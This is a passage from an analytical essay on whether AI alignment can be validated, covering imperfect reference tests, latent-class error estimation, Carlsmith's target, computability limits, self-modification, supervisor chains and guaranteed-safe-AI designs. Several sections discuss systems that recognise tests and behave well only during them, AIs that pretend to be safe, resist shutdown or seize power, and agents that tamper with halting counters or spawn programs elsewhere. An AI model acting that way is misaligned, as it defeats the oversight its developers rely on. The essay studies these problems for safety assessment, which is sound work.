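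People can compare real options without identifying a perfect one. They can find out whether Kanchenjunga is higher than Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. They can also agree that famine in a prosperous world is unjust without deciding whether a top tax rate of 45 per cent is more just than one of 46. Similarly, engineers can agree that an assistant that hides its mistakes is worse than an otherwise identical one that reports them, even if they don't know what the best possible assistant would be like.

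A review in La Vie des idées noted that the comparison with mountains is weak because everybody measures mountains by height, whereas people who disagree about justice often disagree about what to measure. Sen's argument therefore removes the need for a perfect option but not for a criterion, so inspectors of AI systems still have to agree on some of what makes one system better than another.

Inspectors may also want to know whether a system is good enough. They don't seem able to learn this from a ranking of the systems alone, since the best of three dangerous systems is still dangerous. But Estlund (2016) observed in *Just and Juster* that a theory of justice could guide practical choices without a line between just and unjust, as long as it ranked the available options. Inspectors can likewise manage without a line for "good enough" if they include "release none of them" in the ranking.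 They then need to know only whether releasing a system would be better than leaving it in the laboratory, which may be hard to judge but doesn't require a perfect system.

The best-known defence of the ideal is that reformers need it as a goal. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons argued that without such a goal, they may choose a reform that makes society more just today but makes perfect justice harder to reach. Similarly, a climber aiming for the highest summit shouldn't automatically choose the higher of two nearby peaks, since there may be no way on from it. In *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), Ingrid Robeyns accepted part of Sen's argument but thought people still need an ideal for some decisions, such as long-run trade-offs.

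AI developers could face such a choice. One design might be slightly safer now but so opaque that nobody could check its successors, while another is slightly less safe now but much easier to inspect and improve. Simmons's argument would favour the second design if it leads towards the ideal and the first doesn't. Sen's supporters could reply that developers can compare the two sequences of systems as far ahead as they can see, without knowing where either would end. That reply seems broadly right to me, because if there are several ideal systems, or none, knowing that a sequence will keep improving for the foreseeable future may be all the guidance anyone can get.

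### When closer to the ideal is worse

An ideal can also mislead people who cannot reach it. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of the "second best", which considers an economy that must meet several conditions at once to be at its best. They showed that if something prevents the economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others is, in general, no longer the best policy, even if it is still possible.

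Suppose a town's only paper mill pays nothing for the damage it does to the river. In the ideal town, mills would compete and pay for their pollution. As a monopoly, the mill keeps prices high and makes only 100 tonnes of paper a week. If a competitor opened, the two mills would make 150 tonnes a week between them. The extra 50 tonnes would bring the mills and their customers a net gain of £20 a tonne but do £30 a tonne of damage to fisheries downstream. Competition would therefore bring the town closer to the ideal in one respect but leave it £500 a week worse off.

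The same thing can happen with an AI system. An ideal hospital scheduler would have exactly the right goal and pursue it tirelessly. Suppose the hospital can't state the right goal, so it tells the system to shorten the waiting list. A system that made a moderate effort might fill some unused operating slots. A tireless one might also remove every patient who missed a phone call from the list. Both systems have the same goal, and the tireless one is closer to the ideal in effort, but patients would be better off with the moderate one.

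Partial improvements are often worth making. If a system misspells patients' names and also overestimates how long operations take, correcting the spelling will probably do no harm. But developers can't assume that a system with nine of the ideal's ten properties is better than one with five. The same caution applies to OAP, Turner's list of requirements for a goal-less superintelligence, because his argument covers a machine that meets all of them and gives no assurance about one that meets nearly all.

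### Reference tests that make mistakes

Medicine has long used imperfect standards. Doctors evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a reference test, usually the best method they have for telling who is ill. A test's sensitivity is the percentage of ill people it correctly identifies as ill, and its specificity is the percentage of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. Doctors can easily calculate both figures if the reference is always right, but if it isn't, they may blame the new test for the reference's mistakes.

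Imagine that inspectors have 1,000 AI systems, of which 5 per cent are unsafe, and a reference test that is 90 per cent sensitive and 90 per cent specific. On average, it will give these results:

| | Reference flags | Reference clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Suppose someone now invents a perfect test, which flags the 50 unsafe systems and no others. Inspectors who trust the reference believe that 140 systems are unsafe, and the new test flags only 45 of these. They calculate its sensitivity as 45 divided by 140, or about 32 per cent, and will probably reject it. A test that merely copied the reference, mistakes included, would appear to be 100 per cent sensitive.

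The problem gets worse as unsafe systems become rarer, because the reference's false alarms then outnumber its correct ones by more. If p is the proportion of systems that are unsafe, a perfect test's apparent sensitivity is

p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

where the sensitivity and specificity are those of the reference. With the same reference, a perfect test would appear to be 90 per cent sensitive if half of all systems were unsafe, but only about 8 per cent sensitive if one in a hundred were.

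One remedy is to investigate the cases where the two tests disagree, which requires a third method that is better than the reference. In this example, a careful enough investigation of the 100 disagreements would find that the new test was right every time. It would still miss any mistake that both tests make, since nobody would look again at an unsafe system that both had cleared.

A gold-standard AGI couldn't serve as a perfect reference until someone had built it and established that it met the standard. Until then, inspectors could only compare a candidate's behaviour with their own estimate of what the gold standard would do, which would be an imperfect reference. Even a correct estimate might mislead them if several different systems can be maximally aligned, because a candidate could then behave differently from the reference without being any worse.

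### Estimating errors without a gold standard

Statisticians can sometimes work out how often tests are wrong without knowing the truth about any individual case. They treat the true condition as a hidden, or latent, class and look for the error rates that would best explain how often the tests agree and disagree. S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter published an influential version in 1980. It uses two tests and two populations, and the condition must be more common in one than the other.

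When applied to AI systems, the method has six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the proportion of unsafe systems in each population. Testing a system has four possible outcomes: both tests flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The proportions of these outcomes add up to 100 per cent, so each population gives three independent figures, and two populations give six. That is enough to find the six unknowns if the tests do better than guessing. A single population would give only three figures for five unknowns.

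The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, and that the tests make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the proportion of systems that both tests flag is

p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

where Se and Sp are each test's sensitivity and specificity. Multiplying the sensitivities is correct only if an unsafe system that gets past one test is no more likely than other unsafe systems to get past the other.

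This rule fails when the tests share a blind spot. Suppose two laboratories have each built 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe at the first and 400 at the second. At both, half of the unsafe systems have a fault that neither test can detect, perhaps because these systems recognise both tests and behave well during them. Each test flags 90 per cent of the other unsafe systems, but only 10 per cent of those with the undetectable fault, so it catches only half of all the unsafe systems. Each test also flags 10 per cent of the safe systems.

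The test results would be exactly the same if the systems with the undetectable fault were safe. Hui and Walter's method would therefore estimate each test's sensitivity at 90 per cent instead of the true 50, and the number of unsafe systems at each laboratory at half the true figure. The model would fit the results perfectly, and testing a million more systems would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

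Statisticians can allow for mistakes that tend to occur together, but this adds unknowns without adding data to estimate them. They need either a test that fails for different reasons or some systems whose true condition they already know. Engineers could supply such systems by deliberately building in faults and seeing which tests find them, but they can build in only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

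### A less demanding target

Inspectors could judge a system more easily against a target that didn't require perfection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes one in a series of essays on solving the alignment problem. By his definition, people solve the problem if they build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control of AI, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

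Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown or deceiving people about its abilities. People lose control if rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. The benefits include curing diseases and ending poverty, but people only need access to them. A society that could use its AI to cure cancer but decided not to would still have solved the problem.

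There are other ways to avoid failure. People might not build superintelligent agents at all, which Carlsmith calls avoiding the problem, or they might build them but only be able to use them safely for limited work such as mathematical research, which he calls handling it. Either course could still provide the main benefits if people got the rest from another source, such as less capable AI. He would also accept giving up some of the benefits if keeping control required it.

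Carlsmith's definition doesn't require what he calls "complete alignment", in which an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. It also doesn't require permanent safety, or a method that would work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build. Turner's goal is much closer to complete alignment, and he wants it to last forever. Carlsmith would rather have safe superintelligent AIs help with the later problems. He thinks that if those AIs tried their hardest and couldn't find a safe way to build more powerful successors, people working alone wouldn't have found one either.

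This target doesn't require a ranking of all possible systems. The inspectors who couldn't choose between P and Q in the earlier example could pass both if both were useful and unlikely to go rogue. Some cases would still be borderline, because designers don't always know what they intended in situations they never imagined. But Carlsmith thinks it is often enough to prevent behaviour that the designers would clearly have rejected after a little thought, such as an attempt to kill everyone.

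Carlsmith's definition is easier to satisfy partly because it leaves so much out. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbouring country hasn't gone rogue. A company could also count as having solved the problem even if a rival's rogue AI was about to take over. Carlsmith acknowledges that his target is only intermediate. Turner's goal of serving all humanity would exclude the obedient general, so a system could meet Carlsmith's definition and still fall far short of Turner's gold standard.

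### Whether near misses are safe

Some researchers think that a superintelligence with almost the right values would be nearly as dangerous as one with entirely the wrong ones. Suppose a system's goal is to make people healthy, well fed and contented, but its designers forgot to include people's freedom to run their own lives. With modest powers, it might open clinics and improve school meals. If it could rearrange the whole world, it might keep everyone in comfortable confinement and drug them to keep them content. The same omission does far more damage when the system has the power to pursue its goal to the limit.

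Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Carlsmith's reconstruction in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), they argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange motives that merely happened to earn high scores in training. They also argue that the world such an AI most wants would be almost worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it.

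Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous. He replies that developers should build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, instead of one that pursues its own long-term goals in this way. Refusing depends on what the AI does now rather than what kind of world it wants, and he thinks this leaves more room for error. An AI might have a slightly different concept of honesty from ours, which he calls "schmonesty", and still tell the truth whenever a lie would be dangerous. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough for ordinary use even if a specially altered picture of a cat would fool it but not a person.

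Carlsmith goes further and suggests that the usual arguments for expecting an AI to take over apply about as well to one with perfect long-term values. By his definition, an AI that takes over has gone rogue even if the outcome is good, so a gold-standard AGI might fail his test.

Carlsmith's alternative has problems, several of which he describes himself. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making a company profitable over ten years, and power is useful for that. An AI that won't lie may find a way to gain power without lying. A large enough reward will outweigh an aversion to lying that is too weak, while one that is too strong may make the AI too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in machines smarter than people, and hopes that any period when people have to do so will be short.

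He has a good answer to the claim that values must be exactly right, but it depends on the AI refusing to take power when it could succeed. Developers can't safely create those situations, so they have to predict the AI's behaviour from situations in which going rogue would fail. An AI that was only pretending to be safe would have a strong reason to behave well in them.

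## What logic and computability rule out

A proof that an AI system is safe would cover even the situations developers can't safely create for testing. If "maximally validated" means certainty, validation will probably require proofs.

Several theorems limit what anyone can prove about computer programs, and some authors conclude from them that nobody will ever verify that an AGI is safe. How much the theorems rule out depends on how much assurance people want, and about which systems. A regulator might want a procedure that gives the right verdict on any system a company submits. A company might only want to be certain that the one system it is about to release is safe, or might settle for high confidence.

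### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

According to Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, an AI system can't be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner all at once, under strict definitions of these terms. The system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, and abstaining doesn't count as wrong. If the system is randomised, every answer it could give must be right.

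A group of people *trust* the system if they assume it is accurate. They may assume this because of a proof, a long record of tests or both, and they may be mistaken. A system can also be accurate without anyone trusting it. The system is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is deciding whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it eventually stops, whatever its input. Call the AI system A, and suppose for now that A isn't randomised and always finishes. They construct a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. (There are standard ways to give a program access to its own code.) If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever; otherwise, G stops at once.

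If A is accurate, it can't output "well-behaved", because G would then run forever and the answer would be wrong. So A outputs something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G is well-behaved. They have solved a problem that A can't, so A isn't a human-level reasoner.

The full proof also covers systems that are randomised or that sometimes run forever. G can't simply run such a system, since it might wait forever for an answer. Instead, G takes as input a program P and a *trace*, a step-by-step record of A examining a program. G checks that A could have produced this trace when examining P, and that the trace ends with the verdict "well-behaved". If either check fails, G outputs 0 and stops. Otherwise, G runs P on the same input and outputs the word "Not" followed by P's output.

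The first of the proof's two lemmas is that if A is accurate, G is well-behaved. G can check a finite trace in finite time, so only P could keep G running forever. But G runs P only when A has classified P as well-behaved, and if A is accurate, that classification is correct.

The second lemma is that A can never judge G to be well-behaved. Suppose it did, and someone gave G a pair consisting of G's own code and the trace of that judgement. Both checks would succeed, so G would run itself on the same pair and put "Not" in front of the result. Its output would then equal that same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state this lemma for any A, but it requires A to be accurate. If A wrongly judged G to be well-behaved, G would keep calling itself and never output anything. The theorem still holds, because it is only about accurate systems.

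People who trust A conclude that G is well-behaved by assuming that A is accurate, not by reasoning better than A. Without that assumption, they can prove only that G is well-behaved *if* A is accurate, and A may be able to prove that too. If A also assumed that it was accurate and announced that G was well-behaved, G would loop forever and the announcement would be false.

People can be in the same position as A. Suppose someone asks Maria, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. A friend who trusts Maria never to give a wrong answer can work out that she will stay silent, so the correct answer is no. The friend can give that answer because the question is about Maria, not because the friend is cleverer. Panigrahy and Sharan don't make the claim, made by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, that human minds can do things no machine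 can.

Developers could train a new version of A that recognises G, but the new version would have its own G. A similar result holds when the question is whether a program stops within a given number of steps, say a million. The program in this case stops as soon as A answers that it won't stop within a million steps, and otherwise runs forever. If A gave this answer early, the program would stop and the answer would be false, so an accurate A can't answer until the time is almost up. But people who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time.

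The same construction works for harm. A program can run A on its own code, then do something harmful if A certifies it as harmless and something harmless otherwise. As long as A always finishes and running it does no harm, people who trust A's certifications know the program is harmless, but A can't certify it.

### Systems that are only calibrated

Panigrahy and Sharan relax the requirement of perfect accuracy and ask only that a randomised system be *calibrated*. If the system outputs "halts" for a program with probability p above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same applies to "does not halt".

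Their program for this case repeatedly runs A on the program's own code to estimate p. If A outputs "halts" more than half the time, the program loops forever, and if less than half, it halts. If p is 0.8, the program will almost certainly estimate that p is above a half, so it halts at most 1 per cent of the time, but calibration requires at least 55 per cent. If p is 0.3, the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time, but calibration allows at most 55 per cent. If p is exactly 0.5, the program usually keeps sampling forever and halts at most 10 per cent of the time. So p has to be zero, which means A never outputs "halts" for a program that nearly always halts.

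Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, but their proof doesn't quite establish this. A could output "does not halt" a fifth of the time and still be calibrated by their definition, because 0.2 is within 0.25 of the true probability. Even then, A would hardly be more useful than if it always abstained.

People usually mean something weaker by calibration than Panigrahy and Sharan do. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. She can still be badly wrong about a particular day. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be nearly right about each program individually, including one built to defeat it. If A gave 1,000 programs a 90 per cent chance of halting and 900 of them halted, it would be calibrated in the usual sense, even if a program like G was among the 100 that didn't.

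Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is also demanding, because a single contrived problem can disqualify a system. Song and colleagues require an AGI to do *most* cognitive work as well as people can. Under the theorem, a system can meet that definition while being accurate and trusted, provided it sometimes outputs "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan say that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser versions of their three properties may be compatible.

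They also suggest, more speculatively, that self-reference may arise in practice once systems are general-purpose. I can imagine a company using an AI to approve software updates, including updates to programs that call the same AI. But the AI could reasonably refer those cases to someone else. The theorem rules out a system that people can rightly assume is infallible and that never has to abstain on something they can prove, but a gold-standard AGI needn't have both properties.

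### Every program and one program

G shows a limit of one particular system, but a theorem from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation is much broader. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never recommends a fatal dose", rather than how its code is written, such as "contains fewer than a hundred lines", which is easy to check. A behavioural property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

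A perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Suppose we want to know whether a program M stops. We can write a new program that runs M without letting it affect anything outside, then opens the gates of a prison if M stops. The gates will open if and only if M stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a program would open the gates could also tell whether any M stops.

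An AI system is a program, and "never helps anyone make a nerve agent" is a non-trivial property of its behaviour. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a universal alignment checker, meaning one that gives the right answer for every program. But it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, suppose a program reads a temperature, then outputs "heating off" if it is above 20 degrees and "heating on" otherwise. We can prove from this rule that the program will never turn the heating on above 20 degrees, without testing any of the infinitely many temperatures in that range.

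Some programs are much harder. One example is a program that searches for positive whole numbers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and opens the prison gates if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that there are no such numbers, but nobody could prove it until Andrew Wiles did in 1994. His proof shows that the gates will stay shut. Rice's theorem did not rule out this proof, because it had to cover only one program.

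The behavior of some programs can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. One example is a version of the search that opens the gates only if it derives a contradiction from those axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if the standard axioms are consistent, the gates will never open, but nobody can prove that from those axioms. Mathematicians could add stronger axioms, but the same difficulty would arise for a program that searched those for a contradiction.

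Some individual systems may be safe without being provably safe, such as a prison gate whose safety depends on the consistency of mathematics. But no one has a good reason to build such a gate. Developers can choose to build a program whose safety is easier to prove, as the designers of provably safe systems try to do.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's results, arguing that powerful enough AI models will be unpredictable. For some inputs, a system that can carry out any computation will do things that no general method can predict. But its owners may still be able to prove particular limits on it. For example, if their payment software accepts instructions only from a different program, they don't have to predict everything the AI will think of to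 prove that it can't spend their money.

Rice's theorem matters more to Turner's idea of an international standard, because inspectors would have to judge whatever systems companies submitted, and no algorithm could correctly sort all of these into safe and unsafe. Inspectors could avoid the problem by certifying only systems that come with a proof they can check. They would then reject some safe systems, but they could avoid certifying any unsafe ones.

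### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose that developers build systems from parts and operations they have already proved to have the right properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to align it. In particular, they propose that developers build only AI that always halts.

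Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already solved outer alignment by writing a *judge*, a program that looks at a system's input and output and returns true or false. They ask whether the system's outputs always satisfy the judge. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always halts. If every input is L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

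This check works only if the machine halts and its inputs have limited length. Suppose we rewrite the Fermat program so that it takes a number N, tries all combinations of numbers up to N, opens the gates if it finds a solution, and then stops. The new program halts for every N, but before Wiles, nobody could have proved that no N would open the gates, and trying every N would have taken forever. Melo and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that guaranteed halting is enough to make alignment decidable.

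They also suggest a method that needs less computation: run the judge each time the system produces an output. If the output passes, the system releases it, and if not, the system releases a standard output already known to pass. The combined system is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the judge, however strange the network inside it is. Unlike the exhaustive check, this method is one developers could use today if they had a suitable judge.

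The judge and the standard output are hard to find. There may be no harmless output to fall back on, as with the dam in the flood. A judge that considers one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up. If a bank's judge blocks any payment above £10,000, an AI could still empty an account with repeated payments of £9,000.

Melo and colleagues recognise a related problem with AI agents, which typically run a model repeatedly in a loop. The model halts every time, but the loop might not. They suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a certain number of steps. Alternatively, developers could give the agent a utility function that makes continuing more and more costly:

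U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with operating time t until it exceeds every possible reward. The paper's example is the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house because he doesn't know how to stop it fetching water. With such a cost, the broom would eventually do better by stopping.

The counter guarantees halting if the agent can't tamper with it, while the utility function does so only if the agent maximises it. Ensuring that it does is the inner alignment problem, which the proposal was meant to make easier. Neither would necessarily stop an agent from launching another program on somebody else's computer just before it halted.

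Melo and colleagues compare halting to the mortality of living things, and admit that a machine that halts isn't necessarily aligned. Turner, by contrast, wants a system that strives for human benefit forever. The two ideas might be compatible if each machine did a limited amount of work and then handed over to a successor, but people would need to know that every successor was safe too.

### All finite machines

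Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that limiting AI to finite machines that halt moves the difficulty elsewhere without removing it. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing objects and the relations between them. For example, we can describe a computer network using a relation that holds between two computers if a cable connects them. For any one finite network, we can check whether a statement is true by going through its computers. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it is true of *all* finite structures.

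His proof also relies on the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a statement that describes a run of M from its first step to the step where it halts. If M halts, the record of that run is a finite structure that satisfies the statement. If M never halts, no finite structure satisfies it. So an algorithm that could determine whether a statement is false in every finite structure could also determine whether M runs forever.

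A safety claim about all finite structures is therefore easier to refute than to confirm. For a claim about computer networks, we can check every network of one computer, then every network of two, and so on. This search will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but it will never end if the claim is true.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all possible hardware. He concedes that exhaustive search can certify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but adds that the search may be infeasible in the worst case. Some of these checks are at least as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists think the hardest such problems can't be solved in a reasonable time. He gives the example of chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

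For a company with one system to release, this concession matters more than the theorem. A company that wants a guarantee for many sizes of network could set a maximum size, which would leave a finite, though probably enormous, number of networks to check, or it could look for a proof that covers every size at once. For example, suppose computers in a ring share a file that only the computer holding a digital token can edit. If there is one token at the start, and the only thing a computer can do with it is pass it to its neighbour, then no two computers can ever edit the file at the same time, however many there are. Trakhtenbrot's theorem allows this proof because it only rules out a general method that works for every claim.

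Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AGI needs the universal guarantee because it could turn into any of these finite systems as it modifies itself. The strength of his reply to Melo and colleagues therefore depends on what he can show about self-modification.

### When a system rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version, and asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance if the change will preserve the program's safety status. If the rule depends only on what the program does, not on how its code is written, then whether the change preserves that status is also a behavioural property of the program. If some programs have this property and others don't, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide it for every program.

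He adds conditions to ensure that the property is non-trivial. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe and stay unsafe after the change, and the change must make at least one safe program unsafe. The theorem follows easily and seems correct.

He then claims that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes all its answers except the one for input 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An algorithm that always outputs "no longer safe" is therefore right about every program already known to be safe. The undecidable question is whether an arbitrary program was safe in the first place.

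The claim is true for other modifications. Suppose a program counts as safe if it gives a harmless reply to message 1, and each new version replies to message 1 as the old version would have replied to message 2. Even if inspectors have certified the current reply to message 1, they need to know how the current version would reply to message 2 to predict whether the next version will be safe, and no algorithm can work that out for every program. No method therefore handles every kind of self-modification, but people may be able to handle a particular kind.

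Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can be certified to stay safe, and that such a system is no longer general. But if a chess program rewrites its strategy every night and can't alter the part that blocks illegal moves, we can prove that it will never make one, even though it may play differently every day. He accepts elsewhere that his theorem doesn't apply if the permitted changes can't turn a safe system into an unsafe one, though he thinks this restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

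His choice between safety and generality therefore depends on defining a general system as one that can rewrite itself without restriction. That is an odd requirement, because people can do most cognitive work, by definition, and they can't redesign their own brains. An AGI might improve a great deal by learning new facts and skills while its developers kept some parts of it fixed.

Developers could also certify each new version separately. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking takes time, and if a new version starts work before its check is finished, nobody will know in the meantime whether it is safe. Developers can avoid this by waiting for the check, although their competitors may not. Turner sees a more serious problem, which is that no number of separate certificates adds up to a permanent guarantee. That would require a proof covering all future versions at once, which is why some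 researchers study how an agent could justify trusting its successors.

### Supervising the supervisors

If people can't check an AGI themselves, they could use a second AI to supervise it, and perhaps a third to supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this can't unconditionally guarantee safety. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can examine only part of the system's behaviour, and the system could do something unsafe in the rest. A supervisor powerful enough to avoid this problem is itself an AGI that can modify itself, so it needs a supervisor too, and however many supervisors people add, the last one is unsupervised.

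The argument about weak supervisors assumes that they can only watch how a system behaves on a limited number of inputs. But a supervisor could also read the system's code or check a proof about it. The proof about the heating program covered infinitely many temperatures, and a child could check it. Similarly, a powerful computer might take years to find two large primes whose product is a given number, but a small program can check the answer almost at once. If an AGI had to supply a proof of its own safety, a small, simple program might be able to check each step.

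Developers can freeze a supervisor so that it can't modify itself, and Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification then no longer applies. They would have only one fixed supervisor to verify, and he says that a fixed, finite system can be certified, at least in principle.

The checker could still contain a mistake. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) builds a general theory of verifiers around this regress, covering individual mathematicians, the mathematical community, computer programs and hypothetical superintelligences. Each has weaknesses. People can often tell when the main idea of a proof looks wrong, but they miss small slips, and Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. Computers are better at checking individual steps, but their programs and hardware can have faults. A verifier that checks itself might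 have an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct.

Yampolskiy concludes that no verifier can provide a 100 per cent guarantee. His argument applies equally to people, AI, arithmetic and alignment, and to his own paper, which he says "is certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". So if "maximally validated" requires certainty that no one involved has made a mistake, then nothing, including the heating program, has ever been maximally validated.

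But Yampolskiy also thinks that repeated checks can keep reducing the probability of an error, and give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". Suppose a long safety proof has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error. Three checkers review it independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of finding any error, and they never raise false alarms. If all three approve the proof, the chance of a serious error falls to about 1 in 19,000.

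The checkers may share a blind spot, however, as the two laboratory tests did in the earlier example. If one serious error in fifty is of a kind that none of them can detect, the chance that an error remains after three approvals is about 1 in 900. A thousand more checkers of the same kind would reduce it only to about 1 in 950. Reducing it much further would require a different kind of check, such as a program written by another team or a test of the finished system.

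None of the theorems rules out high confidence in one system. The word "maximally" causes a problem, though, because if people can always add another useful check, no system is ever maximally validated. A definition of Turner's "practical-maximal-validation" would need to specify how small the remaining chance of an error must be and which kinds of check count towards validation.

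## Guarantees built into the design

Engineers who want to prove that a system is safe can choose a design that makes the proof easier to find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this for advanced AI. The AI can be an opaque neural network, but it can't act on the world directly. A separate program, the *verifier*, checks its outputs first and releases only those it can show to be safe. Alternatively, engineers can use the verifier on the AI itself before it starts work. The proposal doesn't involve proving that the AI has good values, or even understanding how it works.

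To show that anything is safe, the verifier needs a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The model has to include uncertainty, even when nobody knows the odds. For example, a driverless car's world model can list everything a pedestrian might do without predicting which she will do, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe in every case.

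The verifier also needs a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable effects in terms of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. "Stay below 50 kilometres an hour" meets this requirement, but "drive as safely as possible" doesn't, because a system could always try to do a little better.

Each of the three parts can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues grade them on separate scales, according to how much safety each approach would provide if it worked:

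| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no explicit model | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
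| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A specification at level 7 would be close to a full statement of Turner's TTQ. The proposal doesn't depend on such a specification, but it needs a strong verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues set the minimum for the verifier at level 8, where tests cover a known share of the possible cases. At level 9, the verifier provides a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

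The guarantee also depends on the world model being right. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The probability that the system meets its specification in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

### A water tower

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch specifications and world models for tasks as different as translating computer code and stabilising the climate, but the sketches do not include proofs. A much simpler task, with invented numbers, shows what a proof would involve.

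Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tower. The specification is that the tower must always contain between 10 and 90 units of water. In the world model, the pump adds between 0 and 5 units each minute, and the residents use between 0 and 3. If the tower contains h units now, the pump adds u and the residents use d, then a minute later it contains

h′ = h + u − d

The engineers require the pump to keep h + u between 13 and 90. If the residents use nothing, the new level is h + u, which is at most 90. If they use 3 units, the new level is at least 10. So a tower that starts at a safe level will still be safe a minute later, and after every later minute. The engineers also have to check that the pump can always meet this requirement. It can, because it can add 3 units when the level is 10 and nothing when the level is 90.

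That argument is the certificate, and it's short enough for level 10. It doesn't depend on the neural network, whose method for saving electricity might be very complicated. A few lines of code can check each amount the network proposes and correct any that would break the rule. Engineers could omit this code if they proved in advance that the network would never break the rule, but that is harder.

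Neither method would help if a water main burst and drained 8 units a minute, because the world model excludes this possibility. If the chance of a burst is one in a million each minute, the formula guarantees only about a 59 per cent chance of staying safe for a year. The true probability may be higher, since engineers might repair the main before the tower runs low. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend having a trustworthy backup and monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. Here, the monitor would raise an alarm as soon as the tower lost more than 3 units in a minute.

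### How large a network people can verify

Proving something about a neural network is hard because the network can behave in so many ways. Many networks are made of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is simple. But a network with 300 of these units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, too many for any computer to try.

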